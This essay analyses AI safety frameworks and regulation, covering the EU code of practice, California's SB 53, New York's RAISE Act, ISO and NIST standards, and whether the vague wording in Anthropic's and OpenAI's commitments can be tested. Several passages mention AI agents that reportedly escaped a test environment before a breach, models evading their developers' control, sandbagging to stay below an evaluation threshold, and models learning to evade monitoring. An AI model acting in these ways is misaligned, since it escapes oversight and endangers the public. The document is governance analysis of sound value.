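#### What the AI Office can check

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. They must also give it unredacted reports on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code could therefore help the regulator trace safeguards to harms while leaving outsiders little better able to do so.

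A report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is one of the code's best provisions. For example, a company that relies on a filter might write that its justification fails if testers with a given budget can reliably get past it. If they do, the company must update the report, and it can't easily argue afterwards that the result was unimportant.

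The code requires much more exact tracing after a serious incident, when the company must report the harm, the victim, the chain of events, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. This report covers most of the links that a signatory may leave implicit before an incident. A company that has already written down its scenarios and the safeguard for each step would find the report much easier to write.

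A company must file an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, describes a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. This suggests that the regulator was not the first to know, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, since the post could have appeared within the five days.

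Staffing may limit enforcement more than the wording does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. "Appropriate" can work as a standard if skilled inspectors can question a company about it, but otherwise it is close to self-assessment.

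Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still depends partly on criteria that providers define for themselves. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

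The criticism is partly right, but signatories must record the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation and show them to the AI Office on request. If they rely on a particular best practice or newer method to comply, they must also record why they chose it. The office can therefore ask a signatory why it stopped testing. A taxonomy would still help the office compare answers, because without a shared list two companies could record different things as key decisions.

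METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, which shows how little of a compliant document has to be specific to a company. The framework draws mainly on the code and has sample language and blank sections. METR doesn't present it as an ideal or guarantee that it complies. But a company that copied the sample text would have a document with the right structure, so the parts worth reading are those a template can't supply, such as the scenarios, tiers and test results.

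### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to the EU code. It defines the harm in detail but prescribes very little about how a company should connect its safeguards to that harm (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

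- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies how severe the harm must be and part of the route to it. It is clearer than Anthropic's plain-language "catastrophic risk" and sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths, so legislators lowered it before passing the bill.

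The definition also sets a useful baseline by excluding harm from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model. A company therefore can't dismiss the danger of its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's model would give the same ones. Several companies make that comparison when they measure marginal risk in their own frameworks.

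But the definition leaves out some serious harms. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware and attacks 300 hospitals at once, causing losses of $4 million at each. The $1.2 billion in damage arguably comes from a single incident, so it passes the severity test. On a plain reading, the definition still excludes the attack because people directed it. If the model had run the attack alone, the definition would cover it. And if the gang attacked the same hospitals one at a time over a year, each attack would be far too small to count.

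California thus defines a cyber catastrophe by who controls the model. That definition fits the danger of autonomous agents, which the Hugging Face breach made much more concrete, but it leaves out the criminal misuse that many company frameworks address. The EU code covers both, since its cyber offence category includes helping malicious people carry out attacks.

#### What a framework must contain

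A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The ones closest to traceability are:

- thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- mitigations, applied according to the results of the company's assessments;
- reviews of whether those mitigations are adequate before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
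- third parties' assessments of the risks and of how effective the mitigations are;
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The remaining subjects are standards and best practices, updates to the framework, security for unreleased weights, incident response, and internal governance.

SB 53 ties mitigations to assessments, and assessments to the defined harm, so an unrelated safeguard would not fit this structure. But the company only has to describe "how" it approaches each subject. It does not have to provide scenarios, a probability or a threshold that a safeguard must meet. A California State Assembly analysis of the earlier version said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, and the final text also leaves these choices to companies. This was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader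 bill in 2024, and another analysis for the Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch".

#### Why the law may reward vague promises

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. The drawback is that a company takes on more risk of being fined when it makes exact promises, because they are easier to break.

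Suppose two hypothetical companies use identical filters. One commits in its framework to stopping at least 80% of attempts to get malicious code, while the other commits only to using appropriate filters. If a test finds that both filters stop 70%, the first company has probably violated the law. The second can argue that 70% was appropriate, and the state would have to prove otherwise even though the framework sets no standard.

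Both companies could also change their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the first company foresaw the problem, it could lower its target to 65% and explain why. Critics could examine the explanation, but the law sets no standard it must meet.

Several of the law's provisions discourage vagueness. A developer would break the law if it wrote nothing about thresholds or mitigations, whatever else it promised. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so a company that called an untested filter "robust" could violate this ban. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and a vague statement is easier to defend as reasonable.

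The fine is probably too small to determine how companies word their commitments. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the full duties cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity is likely to matter more, and lawyers who want to avoid both will prefer "appropriate" to a number. SB 53 therefore encourages vagueness, but companies that want outsiders to trust them still have a reason to be exact, and some published numbers before the law existed.

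Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These sources are much more useful for revealing a broken rule, such as a skipped test, than for showing that a safeguard fell short of an undefined standard.

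California's first big case over a frontier model's behaviour shows how specific assurances can create legal exposure. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance provision, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while agents had already escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack.

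If OpenAI had never described its oversight, the California Attorney General would have had less to call misleading. But the state also alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous, and that the attack was foreseeable. That kind of claim depends on the harm and the precautions, so a company can't avoid it by promising less. It also gives a company a reason to write down its threat models, since a court may later ask what it foresaw.

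### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on March 27, 2026 signed amendments that put it in its final form. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, as they must in California.

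Hochul asked for the amendments because the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's law, which specifies companies' duties more clearly but lets companies decide how exact their own promises are.

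| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and adhere to it |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

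Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original fines were $10 million and $30 million. Lowering them weakens the penalty for breaking a framework, but also gives companies less reason to keep the framework vague. Raising fines without defining what a framework must promise would probably make companies' lawyers more cautious and their frameworks less informative.

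New York could solve this problem through regulation. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If its powers extend that far, the office could require each framework to name a scenario for every catastrophic risk and the safeguard that interrupts it. Vague wording, which now serves mostly as a defence, would then itself be a violation. The department is a plausible place to write such a rule because banking supervisors are used to asking firms for scenarios and stress tests.

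### Separate documents for the law

Companies have written new documents in response to the new definitions. Anthropic, for example, keeps its plain-language meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's definition. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks.

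Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the compliance framework it wrote for the law covers them. That framework is therefore the better place to start for a reader who wants to know how Anthropic handles the danger of hacking.

There are good reasons to keep two documents. A statutory definition has to be exact enough for a court, so it will leave out some dangers. Anthropic can use its own policy to discuss gradual sabotage of safety research, which injures nobody at the time and would be hard to fit under California's requirement of a single incident. It can also revise that policy without treating each change as a legal matter.

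A promise's legal weight may depend on where it appears. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If Anthropic broke a commitment it had made only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state might have to prove that it violated the ban on misleading statements, which is harder. Readers therefore need to check whether a safeguard is in the compliance framework, the voluntary policy or both.

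Anthropic seems content with California's definition of catastrophic risk for legal purposes. Its June 2026 policy proposal recommended that a definition for advanced AI developers follow SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own policy still uses the term's plain meaning, so the company treats the two definitions as serving different purposes.

OpenAI has also split its commitments between its Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. The second document's loss-of-control category, which refers to theft and extortion, closely follows SB 53. The statute appears to have led OpenAI to name a harm that its older framework didn't describe. It had less effect on where the commitments apply. SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from internal use, but OpenAI's document covers internal models only in some cases.

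*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the European code shortly before enforcement began. Such a mapping helps a regulator find the practice that corresponds to each legal duty, but it doesn't by itself show which harm the practice prevents. A company can map a filter to a clause about appropriate mitigations without mentioning an attacker.

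### How the two main texts cover the chain

The table compares the EU code with SB 53. The entries show what each text requires a company to provide or defines for it.

| Link | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four compulsory risks, plus any others the company identifies; no figure for severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Actor or cause | Named for theft; otherwise left to the scenarios | The model acting alone, or someone it helps to make a weapon |
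| Route | Scenarios and risk modelling | Three kinds of incident, without the steps |
| Capability | Tests that draw out the model's full ability | An approach to assessing dangerous capabilities |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers | The company's own thresholds |
| Safeguard | "Appropriate" mitigations; security matched to named attackers | The company's own mitigations |
| Test | Tests under attack, in proportion to how much the decision depends on the safeguard | An approach to using third parties |
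| Residual risk | An estimate, possibly in words, judged against the company's criteria | Summaries of the company's assessments |

California's law sets a figure for severity, which the EU code lacks, but the code covers nearly everything else. A company that operates in both places therefore has to produce most of the chain linking safeguards to harms under one or the other. Neither text prevents it from using California's numbers as the severity level in its European scenarios.

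### Technical standards

Standards could give words like "appropriate" a more definite meaning, because regulators and courts often treat compliance with a standard as evidence of good practice. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the EU code lets signatories rely on international standards that cover the same topics. But the existing standards would do little to tie safeguards to harms, because they mainly describe how an organisation should manage risk.

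The best-known American text is version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the standards institute NIST in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. Its closest provision to traceability is that responses to high-priority risks should be "developed, planned, and documented". Organisations should also document the residual risks to users and buyers of the system. An organisation that did this well would have a list of risks with a response to each. But NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so the framework sets out a process without requiring a particular result.

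NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, known as AI 800-1, fits frontier AI much better. Dual-use models can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers start by anticipating how people could misuse a model, then plan how to manage the risk, measure it, and make sure they have managed it before deployment. The draft is still guidance about process, because the developer decides how much misuse is acceptable. It also concentrates on misuse, so it offers little guidance on models that cause harm by themselves.

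ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. An organisation must assess its AI risks, decide which controls it needs to address them, and compare those controls with a reference list to check that it hasn't missed any. It then writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control.

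This is fairly close to tracing in both directions, because the organisation has to explain why each control is there. However, the controls only have to address risks to the organisation's own objectives, since ISO's general risk standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company could treat a lawsuit over a hospital attack as the risk, instead of the harm to patients, and respond by buying insurance. Certification shows that the company runs a management system, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard such as a filter works.

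ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts the general risk standard to AI. It guides organisations through identifying, analysing and treating risks and recording what they did. A company can use it to organise a threat model, but because it contains only recommendations, a company that doesn't connect a safeguard to a harm does not breach the standard.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance that is closer to company frameworks. Its 2025 reports cover thresholds and mitigations separately. This is practical because different experts work on each subject, but it leaves each company to connect thresholds to mitigations, which is the link that matters most for traceability. The guidance also comes from the companies that will apply it, so it is better evidence of what the industry considers feasible than of what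 a regulator should accept.

#### The European drafts

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a risk management standard for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Unlike the ISO texts, it has to support a legal duty to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company can't substitute its own business objectives for these.

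Article 9 of the Act requires traceability more clearly than any of the other laws. Providers must adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures designed to address the risks they have identified. They must also judge that both the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. This resembles the rules for medical devices. Article 9 prescribes a process and requires a result, although the provider is the first to judge whether it has achieved that result.

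The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and frontier models. A company selling software to sort job applications would therefore have to pair its measures with identified risks more explicitly than the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon. This is partly because the software has an intended use, which makes its hazards easier to list. But frontier developers have already identified some hazards, and they could pair those with safeguards even though their models are general-purpose.

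The stricter rule is also not yet in force. The EU has postponed the requirements for standalone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to 高. The standards bodies could use the time to specify what must be shown for a measure to count as "targeted", and the AI Office could adopt that specification when it next reviews the code for frontier models.

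## Is vague risk language untestable or usefully flexible?

Several parts of a safety commitment can be vague, and a good reason for leaving one part vague may not apply to another. Most commitments include a harm, a threshold, an action and a condition on that action, and some also include a comparison with other developers. The table quotes a phrase for each, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's announcement of its 2025 framework.

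| Vague part | Wording | Company | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Anthropic | Which systems, and how much disruption counts |
| Threshold | A capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | OpenAI | How much amplification is enough |
| Action | "strongly consider pausing" | Anthropic | What the company must do once it has considered |
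| Condition | Tests by outside parties "as appropriate" | Anthropic | When an outside test is due |
| Comparison | Matching competitors' "overall risk reduction posture" | Anthropic | How to compare two companies' whole sets of safeguards |

The companies are more exact elsewhere. OpenAI describes its High level separately for each kind of danger, and Anthropic compares the harm from novel weapons with COVID-19. But exact wording in one place can't make up for vague wording in another. Suppose the company in the invented ransomware case promises to "consider" a filter once a model completes half of the malware tasks. Anyone with the test results can tell when the promise takes effect, but the company can keep it by discussing a filter and never adding one.

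### The untestability argument

The case against vague wording has three steps:

1. A commitment binds a company only if some observation would show that the company had broken it.
2. Many clauses in safety frameworks allow no such observation.
3. Those clauses therefore don't bind the company, and nobody can enforce them or rely on them.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of vague wording has to reject step 1 or step 2.

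Step 2 is too strong, because even vague words have clear cases. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better than Anthropic's own and no more costly to implement. If Anthropic learned of such a safeguard and assigned nobody to work on it, it would clearly have broken the promise, even without a definition of "significant". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from its public systems. A jailbreak that gave anyone such help for months would plainly have shown that the safeguards fell short.

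This reply helps less than it seems to, because companies rarely do nothing, and most disputes concern conduct between doing nothing and doing enough. In the ransomware case, a promise of an "adequate" filter rules out one that stops 5% of attempts. But the company needs to stop 62.5% to keep losses under $25 million a year, and "adequate" doesn't distinguish a filter that stops 60% from one that stops 80%.

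A clause can also look untestable only because the evidence is private. Outsiders can't see how much effort Anthropic puts into copying a competitor's safeguard, but an auditor who could read the project plans and count the staff would have a good idea. Access to evidence doesn't provide a standard for judging it, however, if the clause lacks one. METR had extensive private data when it reviewed Anthropic's risks from automated research, and much of that data still had several plausible interpretations.

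The one outside check that Anthropic promises roughly every year wouldn't settle such questions either. Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a risk report came out late, but wouldn't judge whether the report's argument was sound.

#### Can a vague promise change behaviour?

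Step 1 is harder to dismiss, but some evidence counts against it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, credits the older policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work. He says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy, which also helped to bring in teams with other work to do. Yet the standard they were working towards had no pass mark. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic declined to specify how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have or what result would count as a failure.

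So an inexact standard can guide people who want to meet it, especially if a responsible officer inside the company can settle what it means. But this is the account of an employee, Karnofsky, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy. He also reports that staff were confused about what the matching security standard required. One interpretation was unambitious, and another was unrealistic. Vague wording seems to have worked only where staff already agreed on the goal.

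The claim that vague risk language is untestable is therefore too strong. A vague clause can rule out extreme conduct and motivate willing staff, but it gives outsiders very little to rely on in the cases they are most likely to dispute.

Even an exact clause may not bind a company for long, because the company can rewrite it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not have to publish a change before the day it takes effect. But exact wording lets readers see what the company has given up, as many did when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy.

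### Anthropic's move from required safeguards to strong arguments

Version 2.2 was quite specific about what Anthropic would do if it fell behind on safety. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it then lacked the required ASL-3 safeguards, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need these stronger restrictions.

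But for higher thresholds, Anthropic promised to stop without fully specifying what would allow it to continue. It expected its next weapons threshold to require "ASL-4" safeguards, but said only that it planned to describe them in a future update. For the highest research threshold, it specified security that would stop state-backed thieves, and added that it might need more.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic replaced lists of safeguards with a duty to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe had not become significantly more likely. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for safeguards already in place, but considers lists of safeguards "overly rigid" for future models.

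#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough.

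Only this last reason supports vague wording. The collective action problem is a reason to promise less, or to make the promise depend on what competitors do, and either promise could be worded exactly. Companies have an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed because of the burdens that follow. A vaguer threshold makes this problem worse because it makes the declaration easier to avoid. Having someone outside the company make the decision would do more to fix it.

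Karnofsky's defence relies more on experience. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to have evidence that would persuade governments.

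This is a good objection to a policy that makes a pause depend on one threshold. A company can tolerate classifiers for a year while it waits for better evidence, but it would find a year without training new models far harder to accept, and its competitors would not wait. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to reach the higher security levels in time without a pause that might last years or restrictions nearly as severe.

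#### Is a modest promise better than one nobody will keep?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to admit constraints than to leave in place promises the company won't keep.

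Those who defend Anthropic's smaller promises are right that an honest small promise is better than a false large one, but a small promise can still be exact. They suggest some exact ones, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain capability. Neither would force Anthropic to fall far behind its competitors, and an auditor could check both quickly. Their argument explains why Anthropic promised less, but not why it made its remaining commitments harder to check.

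The large promise also had some value even if Anthropic would probably have broken it. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model in breach of the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release won't cause the same reaction. Karnofsky sees an advantage in the new approach, since staff can write more honestly about a risk if no conclusion automatically stops the company. Reports without automatic consequences may well be both more candid and less likely to make readers act.

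#### Who decides whether an argument is strong?

Mowshowitz makes a simpler objection to version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "They decide what is a good argument." A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is good. This much flexibility requires a great deal of trust, and Mowshowitz thinks that even readers who trust Anthropic shouldn't extend the same trust to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

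Anthropic largely concedes the point. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until such a third party exists for all developers, each company mostly judges itself. Mowshowitz offers no easy solution, because a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could abuse it. The post argues that the text should be more concrete in the meantime.

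Version 3 does contain some commitments, although Mowshowitz says that nothing in it is one. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Anyone who caught it failing to do any of these could show that it had broken its word. However, most of the precise requirements concern publishing and procedure. Version 2.2 was clearer about when Anthropic would hold back a model, even if Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was never likely to pause.

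Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, some of which are precise. For example, Mowshowitz lists January 1, 2027 as the date for world-class internal red-teaming. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress openly and not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Readers can tell when Anthropic misses a dated goal, but they can't use the goal to stop a release. Karnofsky argues that ambitious but achievable goals motivate staff better than standards nobody expects to meet. If so, the roadmap may improve safety more than the old commitment to pause did, while telling outsiders less about the worst case.

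### What the other arguments for flexibility justify

Exact thresholds are hard to set because evaluation science is immature. Anthropic once planned to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its full ability in tests, but later dropped the figure because such methods go out of date. OpenAI has doubts about how rigorous safety cases for AI can be, for similar reasons.

But immature testing mainly affects the threshold. A company doesn't need a better test to say whom it expects to be hurt, or what it will do when it finds a problem. It can also write an exact rule for cases of doubt, as Anthropic did in version 2.2, although such a rule is much harder to follow when the safeguard is a long pause rather than a filter.

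#### Gaming, and measuring the wrong thing

A company could train a model to fail a few of the malware tasks, so that it scores 49% and stays below the threshold. Even without any deception, the tasks might measure something that real attackers don't need. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because tests chosen that way could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed so often.

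Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how easily an exact definition can go wrong. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI's own contribution kept it at the normal rate, then AI would have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, even though the overall pace hadn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

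These revisions count in favour of exact wording as much as against it. People could find the flaws because Anthropic's wording was definite enough to be wrong. A vague threshold is easier to game, because the company can decide what "significant help" means after seeing the results. A model that fails exactly the tasks on the official list but passes similar ones would look suspicious, whereas a convenient interpretation leaves no such evidence. OpenAI had to announce that Astra might have crossed its cyber threshold because the threshold was definite, and people noticed when xAI dropped its draft thresholds after a model exceeded them.

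A sensible commitment would keep the question fixed and let the tests change. A company could commit to finding out whether a model enables gangs of modest skill to break into hospital computer systems, publish the current test and pass mark, and replace them when they are no longer useful. It would need to announce each replacement before seeing the new model's results.

#### Helping attackers

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. Publishing the exact steps that a classifier detects would help someone evade the classifier, and a future model might learn to evade monitoring by reading about how the monitoring works.

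A threat model can be useful to readers without these details. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed the groups that its ASL-3 security should keep out, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It also listed groups the standard did not cover, such as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. The most capable thieves could learn from this that Anthropic wasn't promising to stop them, but they probably assumed so already. Publishing the lists also let everyone else debate whether Anthropic had chosen the right groups. Where the sensitive details matter, a company can give them to a regulator, as signatories of the EU code must.

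#### Harms nobody has foreseen

Few people writing a framework in 2025 would have listed an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A framework that covered only listed harms would have given the company no reason to act when such an incident occurred.

That is a good argument for an open list, but not for vague entries. Version 2.2 combined an open list with specific entries. Anthropic had to map the actors, attack routes and harms behind each threshold, and then make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking another threat that posed a substantial risk. The EU code's list of risks is open in the same way.

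Flexibility also allows a company to drop harms from its policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons and listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment. Anthropic dropped all of these in version 3.0, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these risks likely to be catastrophic. If so, saying this in the policy would have let readers compare that judgement with what OpenAI's agents did five months later.

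### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promises to reduce risk have always had exceptions. Its first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then also press the US government to act.

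A small extension of the ransomware case shows why companies want such clauses. Suppose two companies offer equally useful models, and gangs can try each model once. With no filters, losses are $40 million a year. If only one company installs a filter that stops 80% of attempts, losses stay at $40 million because the gangs use the other model. If both install one and the filters work independently, both models refuse in 64% of cases, and losses fall to about $24.6 million.

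| Filters | Share of attempts with a model's help | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 100% | $40.0 million |
| One company | 100% | $40.0 million |
| Both companies | 36% | $24.6 million |

Either company can therefore say truthfully that adding a filter alone would prevent no losses, even though filters at both companies would prevent more than $15 million in losses. Each company's marginal risk is zero when measured only against its competitor. If every developer used this as an excuse, their marginal-risk analyses could all be accurate while the total harm stayed at its maximum. This is why it is valuable that Anthropic must also report absolute risk.

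The example supports a conditional promise such as "we will install a filter if you do". Anthropic has made a similar promise. In version 3.4, it promises to match its competitors' overall safety, delaying development if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for safety. It also promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, for as long as it believes its lead is significant.

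Mowshowitz points out that these promises omit the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. Since April 2026, the policy has noted that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but under this clause it would only "strongly consider" doing so.

#### What happens when evidence is missing

Clauses that compare companies need more exact wording than others because whoever applies them has to know what is happening inside at least two companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, so in practice much depends on what it does in those cases.

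Version 3.0 changed this default, as Williams and Freund explain. Under the older policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to much the same result with perfect information, but when there is little information, the old default favoured stronger safeguards and the new one favours weaker ones. This may be the rewrite's most important effect, and someone who looked only for vague words would miss it.

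Companies could make such clauses easier to test by tying them to public facts. For example, a company could promise to adopt a safeguard within 90 days after two named competitors publish outside tests of their own safeguards. OpenAI's clause partly does this by requiring a public announcement.

### When to fix the details in advance

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard required afterward.

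Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to research the right answer in advance, but they cost less to use because people don't have to guess what a court will say and the court doesn't have to work it out each time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 each time. The rule is cheaper overall if people apply it more than 100 times. Kaplow therefore favours rules for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

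Many of AI companies' promises cover events that happen often and in similar ways. Filters screen enormous numbers of requests, companies release new models every few months, and security staff respond to alarms all the time. Companies could set block rates, response times and reporting deadlines for these events in advance and reuse them. A standard such as "strong argument" is more reasonable for the decision to train the first model that might automate AI research, because that decision comes up rarely and nobody has much experience with it.

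However, Kaplow assumes that a court will eventually give the standard its meaning. A ban on excessive speed would achieve little if drivers could decide after each trip whether they had broken it. Under a voluntary framework, the company usually judges its own compliance, which is also Mowshowitz's complaint. The legal case for standards therefore supports Anthropic's approach only to the extent that someone else judges the company's arguments.

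Timing is also a problem. Courts can apply a standard to a driver after the event because the driver can pay a fine and the next driver can learn from it. Judging afterward doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, so someone independent would have to judge the argument before the company trained or released the model.

Published judgements could gradually make the standard clearer. Courts do this through precedent, and after enough cases drivers know roughly what "excessive" speed means. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could have a similar effect if METR explained which arguments it rejected and why, and if companies used those explanations to guide their next reports. Heavy redaction would slow this down by hiding the reasoning from other developers.

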